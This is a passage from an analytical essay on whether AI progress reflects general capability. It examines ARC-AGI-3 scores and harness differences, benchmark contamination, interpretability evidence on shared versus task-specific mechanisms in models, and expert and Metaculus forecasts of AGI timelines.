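ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and accepted it if at least two finished, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it. Somebody who finished every level with one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score 44%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The forum commenter momom2, who puts the human average between 40% and 80%, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking",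 meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to get the result. The scoring does exaggerate the gap, but in March 2026 the best models were also far below the average tester.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The model failed to finish levels, not just to finish them quickly. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the typical human number of actions, so finishing a level at the slowest allowed pace still earns about 4% of its points. In a five-level game, the first level counts for a fifteenth of the score. A model that finished only the first level, at human pace, in four of the 55 hidden games would score about 0.5%.

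The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the record to 7.8%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

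Astra's two scores come from the same hidden games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condense long records of play so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort.

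| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points, even though there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of the gain came from a better record of the game so far.

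#### General memory or a fitted harness

OpenAI had criticised the official harness before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, and argues that tests should match how people use the models.

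ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness for a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0.0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize treats this in *ARC-AGI-3* as people putting their own understanding of particular games into the software. The adapter, by contrast, contains no such strategies, and Astra scored at least 96.7% with it across the hidden games, so the adapter looks like general memory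 management. It also brings the test closer to the conditions of the human baseline, since human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

ARC Prize still has a point. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and removing that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes, which is evidence that it doesn't adapt equally well to every way of working.

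The harness doesn't explain all of Astra's progress. Sol, with much the same memory settings, got only 38.3% on the public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the hidden ones. With the Standard harness, the record rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many reports instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, although those scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits its launch coverage did this too.

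Scores from other harnesses need more caution. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. Outside companies can normally test only on the 25 public games. To show that a high score on those games can mean little, ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

#### What the score leaves out

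With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a successful AI might need far more exploration than a person. That expectation was wrong, at least for games of this kind, and Astra's low action counts are good evidence that it learns efficiently once it has started a game.

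Counting actions leaves out the money spent. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

The count also leaves out everything Astra learned before its first move. Chollet's formula puts prior knowledge in the denominator, and in 2019 he wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. A language model trained on much of the internet has far more knowledge of some kinds than people do. But human testers also have years of experience, including with games, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count that either.

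In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. When an engineer writes a program to solve one kind of problem, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer rather than the program. Here the general system did the engineer's job by building its own narrow tools. Human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize doesn't treat these results as comparable with the human ones.

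### Small solvers built for the puzzles

Narrow tools have done well on the earlier ARC-AGI tests. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entries used test-time training, which means they trained a neural network further on each new puzzle's examples before answering, and the score reached 53.5%.

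A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, with a score of 24%. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on artificially generated puzzles and added test-time training. According to NVIDIA, the model outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. ARC Prize lists the cost as 20 cents per puzzle.

*Less is More*, by Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the contest's prize for best paper. It describes tiny recursive networks, which apply the same small network repeatedly to improve an answer. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports matching their score with a small network similar to a language model, which he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger version of the same idea, with 75 million parameters. The company designed it around the puzzles' two-dimensional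 layout and trained it only on the puzzles.

CompressARC, another 2025 prizewinner, had no earlier training. It learns from one puzzle at a time by looking for the most compact description of that puzzle, as ARC Prize explains.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's network | 76% | 17% |
| NVIDIA's contest entry | – | 24% |
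| Claude Opus 5, a general system | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The comparison is rough because Vakde and Cognizant used public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on hidden ones, and because Opus 5 is far larger than the others. Even so, a network that can't write a sentence can solve three-quarters of the puzzles in a test of how well a system handles novelty.

Vakde's explanation is that every concept the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles require also appears in the training puzzles. Each puzzle's rule is new but combines familiar parts, so developers can prepare a tool for all such puzzles without seeing the test. The small networks' scores drop sharply on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules combine more parts, while Opus 5 loses only about seven points. Its smaller drop could reflect more general reasoning or heavier preparation for both tests.

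CompressARC scores lowest among the small systems, but its score is the hardest to attribute to practice. By Chollet's formula, a system that scores 20% with almost no experience could be more intelligent than one that scores 76% after training on every available puzzle.

Narrow tools also had an early lead in the games. A system called StochasticGoose won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, far above the 0.50% that the best general model scored at the launch in March 2026. Its small image-recognition network learned which actions were likely to change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves while exploring. However, the contest used only three hidden games, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the method as a search that relied on finding a winning combination by chance.

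### When a test becomes a target

The main objection to these tests is that they stop working once developers start to care about them. ARC Prize believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. While testing Google's Gemini 3, it found that the model used the correct ARC number for each colour in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data.

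Developers can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without seeing them, by automating its practice. They can ask the model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles cover the likely possibilities so densely that a hidden puzzle is no longer very new to the model.

Some developers have openly prepared systems for these tests. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which many people took as a breakthrough in general reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and OpenAI staff said they were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without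 them, so the score doesn't show how much they helped.

Keeping tasks secret partly addresses the objection. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the designers deliberately made the hidden games harder and different in kind. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in the 2026 contest found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict scores on the hidden ones. Tuning a system to the public games would therefore help a developer less than on the earlier tests.

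ARC Prize has to send games over the internet to test a closed model, which carries a small risk of a leak, so it keeps half of the hidden games for its own competition. A more serious problem is that secrecy protects the individual games but not their format. Anyone can build thousands of silent games on a 64-by-64 grid. Each game signals when the player completes a level, which is the kind of automatic feedback that reinforcement learning needs.

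Astra's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If OpenAI didn't train it on similar games, the score is some of the strongest evidence so far for the general-capability explanation. Otherwise, part of the score comes from domain-specific investment. In March, ARC Prize leaned towards the investment explanation, arguing that reasoning models succeed in domains where they have enough knowledge and an exact check on their answers, and that companies pay to supply both. In September, it called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

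Freshly written tasks are another partial answer. If a programming contest is held after a model's training data ends, as o3's olympiad was, its problems can't have leaked into that data. But developers can still have given the model huge amounts of practice on older problems of the same type. A test in a programming language with almost no published code would come closer to a task no one prepared the model for, since it would separate the ability to program from practice in popular languages. Even then, a model might fail only because it doesn't know the language's vocabulary, so a fair test would supply a manual.

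Unsolved problems protect best against leaked answers, because nobody has the answers. On a fixed budget, Astra solved only two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open Erdős problems. The low score isn't strong evidence against general capability, since human mathematicians had solved none of the 68. The two successes aren't clean evidence for it, because mathematics is one of the subjects developers train models on most heavily. ARC-AGI-3 tried to make the domain new as well as the questions.

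A low score on the day a test appears can understate general capability, because ARC Prize, like other test writers, chooses tasks that current models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The 0.50% in March 2026 came from games selected partly because models did badly at them, so it understates how models would have done on an ordinary unfamiliar task. Later scores may overstate this, since developers have had time to practise. A fairer test would use tasks that people chose without first checking whether any model could do them, and would test each model once, before its developers learned what the tasks were.

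## What the inside of a model shows about shared skills

Researchers who have a model's weights can study how the model does a task as well as how it scores. A model that does well at mathematics, translation and chess might use the same internal machinery for all three, or it might contain thousands of separate tricks. If those tricks have little in common, a general system is closer to a large bundle of narrow tools. Scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a general factor can arise in both.

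A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which depends on the input. Recording activations shows which neurons respond to a task, but not whether the model's performance depends on them. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking which tasks the model then does worse on.

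The parts of a model that a task depends on form its circuit, and a common way to find them is activation patching. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. Researchers run it on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the activations. They then run the first problem again, but replace the activation of one part with the saved one. If 158 becomes much less likely, that part carried information needed for the answer. A cruder method, ablation, sets the activation to zero or to its average.

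### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used these methods on four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found that the models had neither learned a general procedure for arithmetic, like the one children learn at school, nor memorised the answers.

In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each, were enough to do the arithmetic. Most followed simple rules. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as an even first number. In "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

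Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other rules also supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Even the four basic operations shared only some of their important neurons, and about 45% of those for each operation mattered for that operation alone.

Nikankin and colleagues note that people chose the categories of rules and that the models read several digits as one unit. A model that reads digits separately might learn a more general procedure. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps.

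A narrow rule can be useful in many domains. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features give an approximate sum, near 92, while another encodes the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

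The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

A small trick can therefore also be part of the machinery that different skills share. The 6-and-9 rule does very little computation, but it helps with arithmetic, astronomy and citations. Thomson's sampling theory assumes this kind of overlap between skills.

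### Look-ahead in a chess network

A narrow system can contain something much closer to planning. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program, but the network alone is rated over 2600 on Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers future moves internally or relies on patterns in the current position.

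The study used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. The network keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its choice of move should depend on the square it will move a piece to on its next turn, after the opponent's reply. Patching the activations for that square in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, patching the most influential one lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

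The researchers also trained a simple program to read the later move from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time. On a copy of the network with random weights, a similar program identified the square where that move would land only 15% of the time.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences the network learned in training can override look-ahead when it chooses a move.

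This optimisation is real and fairly powerful on the board, but its mechanism is specific to chess. Jenner and colleagues studied the network's attention heads, which move information between squares, and found 22 that follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow bishops and 29 that follow rooks. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using information about that piece's future square, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A mechanism that depends on how knights and bishops move can't plan a journey or a proof, so finding search inside a system is not evidence that the system is general.

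### Shared concepts and planned rhymes

Anthropic has asked whether its models handle each language separately or whether the languages have a common core. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, although only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three of their simplified circuits. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, though the replacement had to be about four times its normal strength to work.

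The same study found that Haiku plans ahead when it writes verse. When it wrote a rhyme for a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected the feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It also changed the earlier words so that the line led up to the new ending. *What’s the plan?* (2026) describes similar planning circuits in other language models.

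Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they show that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are. The experiments also did not test whether the mechanism the model uses to choose rhymes helps it plan a computer program.

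### A common workspace

The strongest evidence for shared skills comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues), which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activation that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. These patterns form a space they call the J-space, which accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that a person can describe and use in deliberate reasoning.

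When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it activates its internal pattern for "spider" without writing the word. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unwritten middle step, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

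The researchers also tested whether different operations use the same pattern. Inside the model, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered all three questions as if the prompt had named China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

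Shared representation is a weaker property than shared optimisation. The operations that look up a country's capital and its continent use the same internal pattern for China, but each could be a separate mechanism with its own store of facts. A shared representation should still make new skills easier to add, because a new operation can use concepts the model already has. In the threshold model, this counts as general capability even if there is no single planner.

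These are mostly Anthropic's experiments on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### What happens when researchers remove the shared part

A single planning mechanism whose removal harms performance in several unrelated domains would be good evidence for a general-purpose optimiser. Researchers could find the parts of a model that plan in verse, switch them off, and test the model on software, delivery schedules and chess. If performance dropped in all three while reading and simple recall stayed intact, the model was probably using one planner for all four domains. Without the check on reading and recall, the researchers might only have damaged the model's ability to read the question.

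Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks while erasing the ten most active word patterns at each position in the text, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and find answers in a passage. But on translation, analogies, summaries, simple ciphers and sonnets, it scored well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. With the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

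The damage affects unrelated domains and spares simpler tasks, as the test requires. But the researchers erased whichever ten concepts were most active at the time, rather than a planner, so a translation and an analogy lost different information. Repeatedly erasing a shared workspace can harm every task that uses it, even if those tasks rely on quite different skills.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, came closer to the right design by disabling the neurons that mattered most for one task and testing the model on others. They did this for 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, disabling 0.1% of neurons each time. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% in other domains.

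| Domain the neurons came from | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning here includes arithmetic, logic and computer code, so mathematics and code seem to share some neurons. That fits the experiments in which training on mathematics improved coding. Reasoning about people or physical objects seems to depend largely on other neurons, which is evidence against a single reasoning mechanism, at least among the most important neurons.

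However, the method could miss a general planner. Han and colleagues found important neurons by comparing pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The method doesn't count a neuron as important if it is equally active in both, so it could overlook a mechanism that runs the same way on every problem. Each task also required the model to predict only the next token, so there was little to plan.

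The result also depends on the size of the parts removed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five small models. When they removed attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, performance on a task fell about as much from removing another task's circuit as from removing its own. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

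Researchers who remove large parts of a model will find that tasks share components, while those who remove single neurons will find that tasks use mostly separate ones. If removing a large block harms performance in several domains, that isn't enough to identify the block as a planner, because it can do many unrelated jobs.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified attention heads that read and select logical rules in artificial problems. Removing these heads lowered performance on two other logic tests, ProofWriter and ProntoQA. On the knowledge test MMLU, removing any one type of head did no more harm than removing heads at random, but removing all the types together did. This is some evidence that models also use these heads to reason outside formal logic, but applying a rule is much simpler than choosing a plan.

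None of these experiments took a planning mechanism found in one domain and removed it in several unrelated ones. A general planner may not be a separate part that researchers could remove. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the workspace patterns, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less of its ability at school mathematics if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer, and the general procedure could lie in how they try an approach, check it and start again. To test that, researchers would have to suppress this behavior as well as individual neurons, and see in which domains performance fell.

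## How forecasters use milestones

Nobody has shown by examining a model's internals how much of its skill carries over between domains, but forecasters have to make an assumption about this whenever AI reaches a milestone. In the threshold model, AI passes the second domain in 2020 and the third in 2025, in both world A and world B. If AI instead passes the second domain in 2016, general capability in world B must be four years ahead of schedule, so AI should also pass the third domain in 2021 and the neglected one in 2018 rather than 2022. In world A, developers must have started on the second domain earlier or spent more on it, so AI still passes the third domain in 2025 and never passes the neglected one.

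A forecaster who thinks the two worlds equally likely would bring the third date forward by two years on average. But an early milestone can also mean the benchmark was easier than people thought. If the second domain needed only 29 points rather than 33, AI in world B would pass it in 2016 with no change in general capability, and the forecaster should not change any other forecast.

### Questions that try to exclude narrow tools

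A milestone is more informative about general capability if a narrow tool can't reach it, and some question writers try to rule out narrow tools. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when 39 separate tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to, and told them to ignore whether any lab would. This removes most of the effect of labs' choices about what to work on, but a narrow tool still counts if such a lab could build it within a year.

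Several of the tasks have conditions that make a narrow tool harder to build. In Go, the system has to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. By the survey's estimate, that is perhaps 50,000 games for Lee Sedol, compared with a hundred million for AlphaGo. In another task, the system has to play a randomly selected computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. It may train on other games, but its developers can't prepare it for the one selected.

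Forecasters on the website Metaculus work with a bundle of tests instead. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question by a user called Anthony, requires a single unified software system to pass all of these:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the program from a person
- at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
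- a score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, working from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person should find each of these four tests easy. Requiring one system to pass them all excludes a set of four narrow tools behind a shared menu, but still allows a general model whose developers trained it for these tests, which have been public since 2020.

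### Why the Metaculus date moved later

The median date on Metaculus was October 2027 when 1,523 people had made a forecast. It moved earlier, to 2 May 2027 by 18 July 2025 and to 19 April 2027 by 31 August. It then moved later, to 17 October 2027 by the end of October 2025 and to 23 August 2028 by 26 July 2026. This sixteen-month delay looks strange, because general models were improving rapidly on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 over the same period.

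Much of the change in the forecast may be simple arithmetic. In August 2025 the forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance of a date before 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance of one before 19 April 2027. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026. Because the question was still open on that day, a forecaster with unchanged views would discard the 36% and rescale the rest. The new median would split the remaining 64% in half, at the 68% point of the old forecast. Since the old 75% point was 5 June 2030, the new median would be around the middle of 2029.

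The actual median was almost a year earlier than that. By this measure, the forecasters had become more optimistic, even though the headline date moved later. But the median combines many people's forecasts, and those who never updated theirs would also have kept it from moving as far as the arithmetic implies.

The tests themselves may also make the date later. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported a tally by the academic Ethan Mollick in which GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. Those are three different models, so even by this count no single system had passed all three tests. The Turing test result is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who look for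 weaknesses.

Montezuma's Revenge is close to a neglected domain. Companies have little commercial reason to run a leading model through a hundred hours of an old Atari game, and the question requires somebody to test the system and announce the result. The date therefore depends partly on when somebody decides to run the test.

The forecasters' own reasons don't explain much about why the forecast moved from 2027 to 2028. In October 2025, the factor with the most votes on the question's page was a war over Taiwan. An AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna was second, with 22 votes, and published evidence of AI agents completing long chains of steps had one. I wouldn't read the move as a judgement that progress in general capability had slowed.

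### What AI researchers expect

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks researchers about single tasks and also about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks a separate group of respondents about full automation of labour, defined as when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For each question, respondents give dates for particular probabilities, or probabilities for particular dates, and AI Impacts combines their answers into one curve.

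| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest figures come from 1,580 respondents, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The respondents answered in December 2024, before the milestones of 2025 and 2026, so the 2042 forecast doesn't reflect them.

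An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for all occupations is 56 years later than the date for all tasks. Discussing the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asked whether researchers really expected AI to do everything better than people and then "sit on that for several generations". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that full automation also requires economic deployment, but both survey questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

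Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. They point out that respondents were asked about all occupations only after estimating when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when a job they thought would be among the last to go would be. That sequence may lead people to imagine AI automating the economy one job at a time, as in the investment explanation, while "every task" brings to mind a single general advance. This is a guess, but it would explain why respondents expect much the same event so much later when asked about occupations.

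Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks how likely an outcome is by a given year or when it will reach a given probability. In 2023, respondents asked the first way put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those asked the second way put it 17 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement. The direction of change between surveys is therefore more trustworthy than any single date.

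Forecasts for single tasks don't closely track the general forecast. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the task dates were less than ten years away, so they had less room to move. Even so, the later dates for a third of the tasks suggest that researchers weren't simply raising their estimate of one underlying capability. Some of the disagreement will be noise, since each task got only about 250 answers.

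### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Institute in June 2026, gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

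These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Without the condition, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be later than 2050.

The Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert can accept that and still keep the date of 2050, because AGI by this definition depends on the occupation where progress is slowest. If developers invest most in what benchmarks measure, fast progress on benchmarks is little evidence about that occupation. Under the general-capability explanation, this defence fails because the same underestimate should affect every domain, so the forecast date for AGI should also be earlier.

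The chance of reaching several milestones together can depend heavily on whether they are independent. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outdoes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. (A reader disputed whether the summary reported the responses correctly.) If each of those four had a 50% chance by 2030 and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. If one general capability drove them all, it could be as high as 50%.

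### A test from shared errors

Forecast errors offer another way to compare the explanations. In the threshold model, the gap between actual and forecast performance in a domain is

surprise in domain d = a_d × (surprise in G) + (surprise in S_d)

provided the forecaster had the other values right. Every domain shares the surprise in G. Suppose forecasters give an even-chance date for each of ten unrelated domains. If the surprises are independent, AI beats all ten dates with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If they all come from one cause, the probability is 1 in 2. Ten early milestones would therefore be strong evidence of something in common.

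When milestones in several domains arrive earlier than forecast, the shared cause need not be general capability. As with correlated scores, it could be a rise in spending on every domain at once, or forecasters' habitual caution. Counting only resolved tasks also favours early arrivals, since a task that researchers expected in 2035 can be resolved by late 2026 only if it came early. The fair sample is every task with a forecast date before some cut-off, whether or not AI managed it, plus any that came early.

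AI Impacts' single tasks have no official referee, so few of them have a clear resolution date. One example is solving a long-unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve one in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated it. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened.

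| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a coding test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
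| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Every milestone on the list except the last came earlier than forecast. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath in June 2026 helped raise the later score, but the 2025 score of 40% had already exceeded the forecast.

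These six areas are related, though. Mathematics, coding and METR's mostly software-based tasks are similar, and developers train models heavily on all three. Revenue and use at work are consequences of capability rather than separate domains. The revenue row also makes the spending objection hard to dismiss, because forecasters underestimated the revenue of the companies that train the models. Todd gives another reason for his own early misses, which is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A single mistake of that kind would make all his forecasts too slow.

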